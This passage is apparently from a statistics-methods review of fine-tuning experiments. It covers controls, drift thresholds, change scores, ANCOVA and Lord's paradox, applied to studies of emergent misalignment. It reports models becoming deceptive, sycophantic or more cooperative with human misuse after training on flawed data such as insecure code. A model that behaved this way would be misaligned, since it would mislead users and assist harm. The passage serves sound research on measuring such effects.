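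One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, had an average shift of 0.275, which is larger than the average for the models trained on flawed data. No other control exceeded 0.090. Leaving this control out would barely change the average for the controls (from −0.023 to about −0.026), but it matters a great deal for the claim that insecure code misaligned this model. A reader who saw only the change from the starting model could blame the security flaws for a shift that training on code may have produced anyway.

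The secure-code dataset is the only control that does not reuse the prompts of its flawed counterpart. It shares only the subject and format, so the two Ministral models learned from different questions as well as different answers. Domingues and colleagues consider this a possible confound. Ministral's other controls stayed at or below 0.090, so training alone does not seem to make the model go wrong. The remaining explanations are something about the code data or an unlucky run. Repeating the run with new seeds would test for bad luck, and a control with secure answers to the original insecure-code prompts would remove the mismatch in prompts.

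Matched controls also have a statistical drawback. Suppose that repeating a run with a new seed typically moves the rate by s, and that harmless training moves it by d on average. The change score estimates the effect of the flawed content with an expected squared error of s² + d², because it includes the chance variation of one run and all of the drift d. The difference between two independent runs, one flawed and one control, contains no drift but includes the chance variation of both, so its expected squared error is 2s². With one run of each kind, the control gives the better estimate only if d is larger than s. With n runs of each kind, the errors become s²/n + d² and 2s²/n, and the case for controls gets stronger as n grows because more runs don't reduce the drift.

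If a pair shares a random seed, some of the chance variation may cancel in the difference between the two. Domingues and colleagues say in one place that each pair shared a seed and in another that the seeds differed, so it is unclear whether this applies to their differences.

### Setting a minimum size for a change

A study with many datasets may not have the resources to run a control for each one. Chen and colleagues found a less demanding way to allow for drift. They wanted to predict, before any training, which behaviours a dataset would make worse, so they needed a rule for deciding afterwards whether a behaviour had become worse. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, though not every combination.

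Each kind of misbehaviour has its own test of 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. A model answers each question 20 times, and its score on that question is the share of answers that pick the misaligned option. A behaviour counts as having emerged only if the result is statistically significant and meets a minimum size.

To test for significance, they subtract the starting model's score on each question from the fine-tuned model's. They then apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and checks whether the rises have higher ranks overall than the falls. Unlike a t-test, it does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve, which would be a poor assumption here because the scores move in steps of 5 points and many are zero. They test only for rises and require p < 0.05.

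With 200 questions, an average rise of only half a percentage point can pass this test. Such a rise may be real and still be no more than any fine-tuning would cause. So Chen and colleagues also trained the models on six harmless datasets of checked questions and answers, in education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. For each model and behaviour they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the six changes, and set the minimum at

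τ = μ + Kσ

They chose the multiplier K separately for each model. For each of the 20 ways to divide six datasets into two groups of three, they calculated μ and σ from one group and counted how often results from the other would wrongly pass. K is the smallest value on a grid from 0.1 to 16 that kept the average rate of these false alarms at or below 5%. On data left out of this procedure, the rate was 0.76%.

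Suppose the six harmless datasets change a model's sycophancy score by 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 points. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.9. If K is 2, the minimum is about 2.8 points. A new dataset that raises sycophancy by 2 points would not count, even with a very small p-value, because two of the harmless datasets did the same. A rise of 4 points would count if it also passed the significance test.

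In the test set, 95 of 426 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour met both requirements, though some of the changes were tiny. If harmless training barely changes a model, its minimum is close to zero, and across the benchmark 15% of the positive results from datasets outside the harmless six were changes of less than one point. Requiring a rise of at least 2 points in every case would have cut the 95 to 81. The minimum also depends somewhat on the choice of harmless datasets. When Chen and colleagues left out the health questions and recalculated, 8 of the 426 results changed, all from negative to positive.

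The main advantage of this method is that the same six runs per model serve for any number of datasets, but it supports a weaker claim than a matched control does. Sycophantic business advice differs from astronomy questions in subject and tone as well as in sycophancy. If the advice passes, it moved the model further than ordinary factual questions usually do, but the sycophancy may not be the reason. Stranger harmless data, such as the unpopular tastes that Gupta and colleagues used, might also cause more drift than the six sets of factual answers.

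The rule can also miss an effect completely, because its significance test only detects a rise above the starting model's rate. Suppose training on good answers would lower deception by 5 points, while training on flawed answers to the same prompts leaves it unchanged. Comparison with a matched control would show a 5-point effect, but under the rule nothing emerged. That is acceptable for a forecaster who wants to warn developers about models that will get worse, but it is a real gap for someone studying what flawed data does. The fall in deception among EMERGE's controls suggests that such cases may not be rare.

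### Two trained models that serve as controls for each other

Researchers can also leave the starting model out of the calculation. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does this to measure how many points benchmark contamination adds to a score. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. Comparing a model trained on the answers with its starting model would mix the gain from seeing the answers with the effects of everything else the training changed, such as familiarity with the format.

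Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one missing value and four candidates to choose from. A private list determines which candidate is correct, and nothing in the task gives it away, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. Singh then divided the tasks into halves a and b and trained two versions of the same model. Version A saw the answers for half a, and version B saw those for half b. Otherwise both trained on the same background examples. Each version therefore acts as the control for the other, and the effect of exposure is

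½ [(A on a − B on a) + (B on b − A on b)]

If version A were 4 points better at everything, that would add 4 points to the comparison on half a and subtract 4 points from the comparison on half b, so the advantage would cancel. Task difficulty also cancels, because both versions attempt every task.

Singh ran the experiment with two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on tasks in SQL and Python. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the trained versions scored between 24.65% and 25.01%, and the starting models between 24.63% and 25.02%, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Measuring the change from the starting model would therefore have given nearly the same result here, because general training cannot help a model guess a private value. The design would matter more on a test where ordinary fine-tuning changes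 the score.

Singh trained only one version per half for each model and language, so the error bars leave out the variation between training runs.

The bigger obstacle to using this design for misbehaviour is that it measures only effects that stay within the exposed half. Suppose a researcher trained version A on bad medical advice and good financial advice, and version B on the reverse. The comparison would show how much worse each version became in the field where it was trained on bad advice. But if both versions became equally deceptive everywhere, as emergent misalignment might make them, the subtraction would remove the effect the researcher was looking for. Measuring that effect would still require a control trained on good advice in both fields.

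## Level, change score and ANCOVA as one formula

Comparing levels ignores the starting rate, and comparing change scores subtracts all of it. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) estimates from the data how much of it to subtract. When a study compares two groups, all three methods are versions of one formula:

estimated effect = gap after training − b × gap before training

Each gap is one group's average score minus the other's. Comparing levels sets b to 0. Comparing change scores sets b to 1, because the difference between the two groups' changes is the gap after training minus the gap before.

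In ANCOVA, b is the slope of a line. Suppose a researcher plots every unit (a person, say, or a model) as a point, with its starting score on the horizontal axis and its later score on the vertical axis. ANCOVA fits a straight line to each group, makes the two lines parallel, and takes the vertical distance between them as the effect. Each line passes through the averages of its group, so

after₁ = a + effect + b × before₁

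after₂ = a + b × before₂

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives the formula. The slope estimates how much higher a unit's later score tends to be for each extra point it had at the start, using only differences between units in the same group.

*Causal inference and Lord's Paradox* (Lin, 2020) uses an invented drug trial small enough to check by hand. Three people on the drug start with scores of 10, 20 and 40 and end with 70, 60 and 90. Three controls start with 20, 50 and 30 and end with 10, 10 and 20. On average, the drug group starts 10 points lower than the controls and ends 60 points higher. The estimated effect is 60 if we compare levels and 70 if we compare changes. The within-group slope of final score on starting score is 0.36, so ANCOVA gives 60 + 0.36 × 10, or about 63.6.

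Any two of these estimates differ by the difference in b times the gap before training. If that gap is zero, the methods must agree. If it is large, b can decide which group comes out ahead. Model A in the earlier table started 28 points below model B and ended 20 points below it, so the estimate for A relative to B is −20 + 28b. Any b under 0.71 makes A's training look better, and any b over 0.71 makes it look worse. (Choosing b for groups like these, which nobody assigned at random, is the problem behind Lord's paradox.)

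### Two fine-tunes of one starting model

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model separately on two datasets. Its misbehaviour rate rises from 4% to 24% with the first dataset and to 9% with the second. Both runs began from the same weights, so the gap before training is zero and the estimated difference is 15 points whatever b is. ANCOVA could not estimate a slope here, since there is only one starting score.

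The levels still overstate how much each run added, which was 20 and 5 points, not 24 and 9. Someone who took the ratio of the levels would conclude that the first dataset did 2.7 times as much damage as the second, when it raised the rate by four times as much.

A researcher can create a disagreement by accident by testing the starting model separately for each run. Chance might produce a starting rate of 5% for the first run and 3% for the second. The changes are then 19 and 6 points, and the difference between them is 13. But both runs start from the same model, so the true gap before training is zero, and the researcher should pool the two tests and use a single starting rate for both runs. Any error in that rate shifts both changes equally and cancels when we compare them, though it affects the estimate of what each run added.

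### Randomised groups

In other experiments, the units are separate from the start. A lab might have 40 different models and randomly assign each to one of two datasets. This is unusual because it is normally better to train one copy of each model on each dataset. But people can't be copied, so experiments on how AI affects its users often need separate groups.

Random assignment makes the gap before training zero on average, though chance leaves some gap in any one experiment. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, note that change scores and ANCOVA estimate the same effect under random assignment, and that statisticians generally prefer ANCOVA because it is more precise. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, simulated data with a true effect of 0.200. All three methods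 recovered 0.200 when the groups' starting scores were unrelated to the treatment and nothing else confounded the comparison.

The choice of b therefore affects only how noisy the estimate is. Suppose each group has n units, scores have the same standard deviation σ before and after, and the correlation between a unit's two scores is ρ within each group. Each gap has variance 2σ²/n, and the covariance between the gaps is 2ρσ²/n. For a fixed b, the variance of the estimate is

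(σ²/n) × 2(1 − 2bρ + b²)

This variance is smallest when b equals ρ. When the standard deviations are equal, ρ is also the slope within the groups, so ANCOVA estimates the best value of b. Substituting 0, 1 and ρ for b gives the three variances in the table. They agree with the more general formulas in Wan's *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* (2021).

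| Method | Variance, in units of σ²/n | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change scores | 4(1 − ρ) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| ANCOVA | 2(1 − ρ²) | 1.82 | 0.72 |

When the correlation between starting and later scores is only 0.3, change scores are noisier than levels. The starting score partly predicts the later score, but it also varies on its own. Subtracting it adds σ² to each unit's variance and removes 2ρσ², so it reduces the variance only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5.

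The required size of an experiment is proportional to these variances. By the formula in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, researchers who compare levels need 63 units per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the 5% significance level. With a correlation of 0.3, they need 88 for change scores and 58 for ANCOVA. With a correlation of 0.8, they need 26 for change scores and 23 for ANCOVA. The advantage of ANCOVA over change scores is largest when the correlation is low, as *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (2012) points out for experiments in economics.

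The threshold of 0.5 applies only when the scores have the same spread before and after treatment. By Wan's formulas, change scores are better than levels when ρ exceeds σ₀/(2σ₁), where σ₀ is the standard deviation before treatment and σ₁ the one after. If fine-tuning doubles the spread among models, because some go badly wrong and others hardly change, the threshold falls to 0.25. If it halves the spread, change scores are never better. When the spreads differ, the best b is ρσ₁/σ₀, which can be greater than 1 if the spread grows.

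*Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) describes two drawbacks of estimating b in small experiments. ANCOVA leaves one fewer degree of freedom for estimating the noise, which hardly matters with 20 units. A chance gap between the groups' starting scores usually matters more, because the estimate then depends on an uncertain slope. In Lin's six-person trial, the gap of 10 points inflates the variance of the estimate by 16%. With 20 units in total and normally distributed starting scores, the average inflation is about 6%. This makes ANCOVA slightly worse than levels if the correlation is below about 0.24, and slightly worse than change scores if it is above about 0.88. Researchers rarely know the correlation that precisely in advance, so ANCOVA is still a sensible default at that size.

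### Pairing on the same prompts and scenarios

Testing two models on the same prompts also involves subtraction, but the correlation between their scores does not have to exceed 0.5. The difference between the models is the quantity of interest, so the researcher has to measure both anyway. By Miller's formulas, any positive correlation then makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

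Pairing is even more useful in long, open-ended tests, where the scenario can affect the score more than the model does. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, had higher average misalignment scores afterwards. They ran the original model and 13 fine-tuned versions through the same 100 scenarios in Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues also used. Each scenario starts from a "seed", a written instruction to the auditing model (not the random seed of a training run). Another model then scored each conversation from 1 to 10.

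Zeng and colleagues subtracted the original model's score in each scenario from each fine-tuned version's score in the same scenario. If the original model scores 6 in a hard scenario and 1 in an easy one, and the fine-tuned model scores 7 and 2, each model's raw scores differ by 5 points between scenarios, but the change from the original is 1 in both. The subtraction removes whatever the scenario contributes equally to the two models' conversations. It can't remove all of the scenario's effect, because the auditor responds to what each model says and the conversations soon diverge.

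This gave 1,300 differences, which the team used to investigate the rise. Changes in 29 narrower behaviours explained 81% to 87% of the variance in the changes in three overall misalignment scores, and greater cooperation with human misuse was the strongest predictor of all three. But the differences are not independent, because the original model had one conversation per scenario and each of its scores is used in 13 differences. If one of those scores is low by chance, all 13 differences go up together. The team's error bars come from resampling the differences one at a time, so they are probably too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios, keeping each scenario's 13 differences together, would account for the shared scores.

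Chen and colleagues used the same kind of pairing to compare several ways of filtering the data for GPT-4.1, with 1,500 audits of each resulting model. The model trained on data filtered with their forecasts scored 0.12 lower than the one trained on a random half of the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. It scored 0.04 lower than the model trained on all the data, which is not a clear difference. Each filtering method had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

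### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Suppose that s is again the standard deviation of the rate when researchers repeat a training run with new random seeds. If they train R models with each of two recipes and test all of them on the same m prompts, the variance of the difference between the recipes is roughly

2s²/R + D/m

where D is the variance from prompt to prompt in the difference, including the randomness of the answers. More prompts make the second term smaller but leave the first term alone. With one run per recipe, the standard error can't fall below 1.4s, even with a million prompts.

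Adjusting for the starting score doesn't help either. ANCOVA reduces noise by using differences between units at the start, but repeated runs from one checkpoint start out the same and diverge during training.

How much this matters depends on the size of s. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same fine-tune of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seeds. Two reached an accuracy of around 76%, and the third reached only 68.7%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. If that figure is right, a difference of up to 12 points between one run of each recipe could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, that threshold would fall to between 5 and 6 points. But three runs are far too few to estimate s precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

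The outcome in that study was accuracy, and misbehaviour may vary more or less than accuracy does. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a case with much less variation. Five training runs started from the same version of Qwen3-14B, which researchers had altered to refuse fewer requests. The resulting models refused between 13% and 16% of 100 harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The choice of prompts is a larger source of uncertainty here. If each prompt gives a single yes-or-no result, a refusal rate of about 15% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding prompts would have reduced the uncertainty more than a sixth run.

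Emergent misalignment can vary a good deal between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 answers from each fine-tuned model on a ten-point scale. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Both gaps had p-values below 0.001, which is strong evidence that each pair of models differed but doesn't show how much the gap would change with another seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, a study with only one seed could have reported either a gap of 0.99, which was not significant, or a significant gap of 2.06.

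Some studies do calculate their uncertainty from runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines whether a model trained on data generated by another model picks up that model's traits. It uses five training seeds per condition and calculates 95% intervals from a t-distribution, which accounts for the small number of runs. Each interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average. The seeds change the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples, but all five runs use the same generated dataset. The intervals therefore reflect only the variation from retraining on that dataset, and a new dataset from the same teacher model might add more.

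Jose and Stastny instead resampled their four or five runs per condition to get intervals. With four runs, this typically makes the standard error about 13% too small, because resampling measures the spread around the average of the same four values. Resampling runs is still much better than resampling answers from a single run.

Researchers usually use one seed to save computing time. Domingues and colleagues say that trying several seeds and settings for all 104 of their combinations would have needed substantially more computing time. Repeating perhaps ten of the combinations would take less, and would give a usable estimate of s if the variation is similar across the rest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends repeating a run before testing any changes to the recipe, so that researchers know how large a difference to look for.

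### When the slopes differ

ANCOVA assumes that later scores depend linearly on starting scores, with the same slope in both groups. In Lin's data, the slope is 0.79 among people on the drug and −0.07 among controls, and ANCOVA uses their average, 0.36. Three people per group are too few to tell whether the true slopes differ.

In a randomised experiment, a wrong b does limited harm to the estimate of the average effect, because b multiplies a baseline gap that is zero on average. But if the slopes differ, the effect depends on the unit's baseline, so one number can't describe it for every unit.

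Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, faced this problem in an experiment on human attitudes. They asked 835 people in the United States how far they agreed with statements on ten political issues, showed them a text on each issue, and asked again. They randomly assigned participants to neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts from one of three training stages of a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. The outcome was how far people's attitudes moved, so the study measures how persuasive the texts were, not how often the models misbehaved.

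The plan was an ANCOVA with the change in attitude as the outcome, adjusted for the starting attitude. This gives the same estimated effect as an ANCOVA on the later attitude, because subtracting the starting attitude from both sides of the equation changes only the slope on starting attitude, from b to b − 1. Starting attitude did not significantly predict the change (p = 0.155), and Dalmiere and colleagues question whether it was useful to include. But if the slope for the change is near 0, the slope for the later attitude is near 1, so people's starting attitudes may have predicted their later ones very well.

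The data did not fit a common slope across conditions (F(4, 825) = 5.33, p < 0.001). Dalmiere and colleagues still report the planned ANCOVA, with a warning about its main effects, but after seeing the data they added a moderated regression, which lets each condition have its own slope. On average, the model with extra training on persuasive arguments moved attitudes by 0.076 more than the model trained only on conspiracy websites. In the moderated regression, this advantage was 0.146 for people who started with low agreement, 0.075 for those in the middle and 0.019 for those who started with high agreement. The advantage may shrink partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

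The test for a common slope covered all five conditions at once, so it doesn't show that this advantage varies. Some of the other regression estimates are also hard to reconcile with the averages. GPT-4's texts and the neutral texts moved attitudes by almost the same amount, 0.055 and 0.056, yet the regression estimates an advantage for GPT-4 of between 0.096 and 0.151 at all three starting points. The evidence that the slopes differed is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the effects varied.

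A fine-tuning study that uses ANCOVA should plot later scores against starting scores for each group before reporting a single adjusted difference. A test for different slopes will usually miss a real difference when each group has only a handful of models, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that one slope is enough.

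## Lord's paradox: comparing models that start from different rates

When researchers assign training at random, change scores and ANCOVA estimate the same effect, and the choice between them affects only precision. But nobody assigns models to families at random, and one family may misbehave three times as often as another before any fine-tuning. The two methods can then give different answers about which family the fine-tuning harmed more, no matter how many models and prompts the study includes. Statisticians have argued about this problem since 1967, when Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service described it in a short note about students' weight.

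### Lord's dining halls

In Lord's story, reproduced by Tennant and colleagues (2026), a university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between the sexes. It weighs each student in September and again in June. Two statisticians, whom Senn (2018) calls John and Jane in *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord’s Paradox*, study the results.

John compares each sex's average weight in September with its average in June, and neither has changed. He therefore finds no evidence that the diet affected the students' weight, or that it affected one sex more than the other.

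Jane uses ANCOVA. The slope of June weight on September weight is about the same for both sexes, so she fits two parallel lines. The boys' line is clearly higher: among students who weighed the same in September, the boys weigh more in June. Jane concludes that, after allowing for the difference in starting weight, the boys gained more.

Both calculations are correct, because individual students gain and lose weight even though the averages stay the same. Suppose the boys average 75 kg and the girls 55 kg, and a boy and a girl both weigh 65 kg in September. He is light for a boy and she is heavy for a girl. Unusual weights tend to move back towards the group's average, so he will probably gain weight and she will probably lose it.

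### The same numbers from two model families

Suppose a lab fine-tunes many models from two families on the same flawed data. The average rate of misbehaviour is 30% in family A and 10% in family B, both before and after training. Within each family, a model that starts one percentage point above the family average ends half a point above it, on average.

Neither family's average changed, so the difference in change scores is zero. ANCOVA subtracts half of the 20-point gap before training from the 20-point gap after training, which leaves 10 points. The table shows where those 10 points come from.

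| Starting rate | Expected later rate, family A | Expected later rate, family B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

A family-A model is likely to end 10 points higher than a family-B model that started at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Each family's average still doesn't change, because most of A's models start near 30% and most of B's start near 10%.

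The data therefore show that A's models did not rise more than B's on average, and that a model from A is likely to end higher than a model from B with the same starting rate. These findings are descriptive, so they don't settle whether A is more susceptible to the flawed data, which is a causal question.

### What would have happened otherwise

Lord thought no method of analysis could reliably correct for differences that existed between the groups before the study began. According to *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox* (Xiao, Higgins and Kasim, 2017), Lord argued two years later that there was no reason the slope within groups should give the right adjustment between them. Lord did not regard subtracting the starting score as a real solution either.

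O'Connor (1973), in *Unraveling Lord's Paradox*, traced the difficulty to information missing from the data. Any adjustment for a starting difference assumes something about what would have happened under other circumstances, and different assumptions can give conflicting estimates.

Paul Holland and Donald Rubin stated those assumptions in the 1980s. Every student in Lord's story ate in the dining halls, so there was no control group. Each statistician therefore has to assume what the students would have weighed without the university's food. John's conclusion follows if each student would have weighed the same in June as in September. Jane's follows if the June weights, plotted against the September weights, would have fallen on one straight line for both sexes, with the slope she found. Neither assumption can be tested with the data. Holland and Rubin concluded that John and Jane both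 describe the data correctly, but that neither causal claim is right or wrong without such an assumption.

In fine-tuning studies, John's assumption is true if the comparison is with no fine-tuning, since a model doesn't change without training. Change scores then correctly show that the flawed data raised neither family's average.

The answer may differ if the alternative is harmless training. Suppose harmless training would have taken any model, from either family, to 5% plus half its starting rate. Family A would then have averaged 20% and family B 10%. Compared with harmless training, the flawed data made A 10 points worse and B no worse, and ANCOVA gives this same 10-point difference between the families. A lab can check this by running the harmless training on copies of the same starting models, which the university can't do with its students.

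### When the family determines the starting rate

The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyzed the paradox by considering which variables influence which. A student's sex influences September weight, which influences June weight. September weight is therefore a mediator, meaning that it carries part of the effect of sex on June weight. A model's starting rate is also a mediator if the model family's pretraining and safety training determine it.

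Let a be the effect on the starting rate of belonging to family A instead of B. Let c be the effect of one extra starting point on the later rate, and let d be the effect of family on the later rate by every other route. In a linear model, the later rates of the two families differ by d + ac. Their rises differ by

(d + ac) − a = d − a(1 − c)

In the example, a is 20 points, c is 0.5 and d is 10 points. The later rates therefore differ by 20 points, and the rises differ by 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0 points. John's zero is the total effect of family on the rise. Jane's 10 points are d, the direct effect of family when the starting rate is held fixed. In Pearl's view, both statisticians are right because they estimated different effects.

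A company choosing which family to fine-tune should look at the 20-point difference in later rates. A company that already uses both families and wants to know which one the training will make worse should compare the rises. The direct effect is useful to a developer who can change the starting rate. If extra safety training lowered a family-A model's rate from 30% to 10% before fine-tuning, the linear model predicts a rate of 20% afterward, still 10 points above that of a typical family-B model.

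This last prediction needs the strongest assumptions, because c has to be the effect of changing the starting rate and not just a correlation. Some models in a family may have had more careful safety training, which lowers their starting rate and also helps them resist flawed data later. The slope would then include the effect of that training, and ANCOVA would give the wrong direct effect.

In their earlier paper, Tennant and colleagues simulated this situation with waist size and later insulin levels. The total effect was 0.200, of which 0.050 was direct and the rest passed through the starting insulin level. ANCOVA correctly estimated the direct effect, but its estimate fell to 0.025 when an unmeasured variable affected both insulin measurements. The change score gave −0.031, opposite in sign to both true effects.

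ANCOVA also needs models with similar starting rates in both families. If all of A's models start above 20% and all of B's start below it, no model in A has a comparable one in B, and the estimate depends on extending each family's line into a range where it has no data. Tennant and colleagues (2026) point out that the boys and girls in Lord's diagram barely overlap.

Tennant and colleagues disagree that John and Jane simply answered different questions. They attribute change to three sources: what the starting value had already determined, random variation, and everything new. Only the new part can be influenced, so they think a study of "change" should try to isolate it. ANCOVA is meant to do this by subtracting c times the starting score. A change score subtracts the whole starting score, which is too much. The excess is (1 − c) times the starting score, so it is larger in the group that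 started higher.

Their earlier paper illustrates the point with uranium rods. Every rod loses radioactive particles over time, and a rod that starts with more loses more. Change scores would therefore differ between large and small rods, even though the same law of decay applies to both.

This is a good reason not to attribute a difference in change scores to the family without further evidence. A change score can still measure what one training run did to one model. Tennant and colleagues accept change scores as a summary of how far a group or individual has moved, but they object to comparing change scores between groups that started from different baselines.

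### When the starting rate determines the training

Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown later simplified Lord's story by leaving out the sexes. In their version, two dining halls serve different diets, and heavier students tend to eat in one of them. Starting weight is now a confounder because it influences both the treatment (a student's diet) and the outcome (the student's weight in June).

The same thing happens when developers choose a training recipe based on a model's starting rate. Suppose they use recipe X on models that misbehave often and recipe Y on the others. Recipe Y brings a model to 5% plus half its starting rate, and recipe X brings the same model to a rate 10 points higher. The models that get X start at an average of 30% and end at 5 + 15 + 10 = 30%. Those that get Y start at an average of 10% and end at 5 + 5 = 10%.

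The four averages are the same as before, but this time recipe X is worse, because the models that started at 30% would have fallen to 20% with recipe Y. Change scores show no difference between the recipes because the harm from X cancels the fall that would otherwise have occurred. ANCOVA gives the correct difference of 10 points, provided that nothing except the starting rate influenced both the choice of recipe and the later rate.

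Tennant and colleagues also simulated a confounder. The true effect was 0.200, and ANCOVA recovered it. Change scores gave 0.119, and a comparison of levels gave 0.351.

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call Jane's analysis of the two halls "unambiguously correct". Senn agrees that John is wrong, but says that Jane is right only on further assumptions. Each diet goes to a whole hall, so even with 100 students in each, the study has only two units. If the halls differ in some other way that affects weight, such as a gym next door to one of them, Jane can't separate that difference from the effect of the diet. She also corrects a difference between halls with a slope estimated from students within halls. The right slope between halls may be different, and she can't estimate it from only two halls.

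Pearl replied in the comments below Senn's post that if Senn refuses to make untestable assumptions, then John can't be unambiguously wrong either. If Senn allows them, Jane is right under the assumption that starting weight is the only variable that affects both the diet and the final weight.

In *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, Senn (2019) simulated 20 pairs of halls. In each pair, one diet made students 5 kg lighter than the other, and the halls also differed at random. Jane's method often gave a highly significant result for one diet, and often for the other. When Senn removed the random differences between halls, the results favoured the right diet in all 20 pairs. Pearl's assumption concerns bias in the estimate and does not by itself give a valid standard error for comparing two halls.

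The same distinction matters for models. If a developer uses recipe X on all of family A and recipe Y on all of family B, the study has two units, and testing 50 models in each family won't separate the effects of the recipes from those of the families. Jane's method is much better justified if the developer chooses a recipe for each model separately, because every model is then a unit.

Using both recipes within each family is better still. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, compares several ways the dining-hall data might have arisen. If the university randomly assigns one diet to each hall, it still can't separate the diet's effect from the hall's. It can if it randomly assigns half the students in each hall to each diet, because whatever is special about a hall then affects both diet groups equally.

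### When a stable trait shifts both scores

John can also be right and Jane wrong. Suppose that family A's models have a blunt style, which the judge wrongly scores as hostile. This adds 20 points to their measured rate both before and after training. Otherwise the families are alike, and the flawed data affect them equally. The gap between the families is the same after training as before, so subtracting the starting gap gives the correct answer of zero. ANCOVA removes only half of the gap and attributes the other 10 points to the family.

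The slope of 0.5 misleads Jane because it comes from differences between models in the same family. Half of that variation may be temporary, such as chance in the sampling of answers, while the difference between the families is permanent. Senn (2006), *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, points out that ANCOVA is unbiased only if the slope between groups equals the slope within them. This example breaks that condition because the slope is 0.5 within families and 1 between them.

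Comparing change scores requires the parallel-change assumption, which economists call parallel trends: without the effect under study, the two groups' averages would have moved by the same amount. A trait that adds equally to the scores before and after training satisfies this assumption, but a trait that the training alters does not. If fine-tuning on polite customer-service dialogues removed family A's bluntness, its measured rate would fall by 20 points for a reason unrelated to misbehaviour, and the change score would include that fall.

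*Examining Lord's Paradox from Causal Inference Perspective* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, derives the bias of change scores and ANCOVA when an unmeasured variable affects the scores. Change scores are unbiased only under restrictive conditions, including equal effects of that variable on the earlier and later scores. ANCOVA is unbiased under a broader set of conditions, which is a reason to consider it but doesn't show which conditions are more common in practice. It is quite plausible that a language model has a fixed style that a judge misreads both before and after fine-tuning, which could affect both scores equally.

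### The dispute over pre-existing groups

Researchers often don't know which of these situations they are in, and statisticians disagree about what to do in that case. The choice of method can matter even in experiments. Xiao and colleagues reanalysed 50 outcomes from 34 education projects in England, most of them randomised trials. In eight of the 50, the groups' starting scores differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Where the starting difference was substantial, the methods' estimates differed in size and sometimes in sign. The estimates were closer when the models accounted for differences between schools.

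Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, recommends ANCOVA when researchers assign treatments at random or on the basis of the starting score. For groups that already existed, van Breukelen says change scores seem less biased. The two methods can't both be unbiased if such groups start from different averages. In a study of depression, change scores suggested that the treatment had an effect, while ANCOVA suggested that it had none.

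Glymour, Weuve and colleagues (2005), in *When is baseline adjustment useful in analyses of change?*, reached a similar view from a study of education and mental decline in 5,726 older Americans born before 1924. More educated people tend to do better on the first cognitive test, but any single test is a noisy measure of ability. Adjusting for the first score therefore removes only part of the original difference in ability between education groups. The remainder can look like an effect of education on later decline, even if there is none. Glymour and colleagues argued that unadjusted change scores are therefore sometimes unbiased when adjusted estimates are biased.

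Tennant and colleagues report that Senn took the opposite side in the 2006 paper. Senn accepted that ANCOVA can be biased in many situations, but found it very difficult to imagine one in which change scores would be unbiased. Tennant and colleagues are closer to Senn's view. In their earlier paper, they suggest that the two analyses by Glymour and colleagues gave different results because they estimated different quantities, and that only the adjusted analysis could have estimated a meaningful effect.

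The blunt-style example is the kind of situation Senn found hard to imagine. But it depends on the full gap persisting, which there is no general reason to expect. Much of the dispute depends on how much of the starting gap would remain if the two groups were equally susceptible. Change scores are right if all of it would remain, ANCOVA is right if the share that would remain equals the slope within groups, and otherwise neither is right.

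In a fine-tuning study, researchers can measure that share by training models from both families on harmless data and looking at the gap afterwards. If a 20-point gap is still 20 points, change scores estimate how much the flawed content's effect differs between the families. If the gap has shrunk to 10 points, ANCOVA with a slope of 0.5 gives that estimate. In practice, researchers would then need neither method, because they could compare each family's result after flawed training with its result after harmless training.

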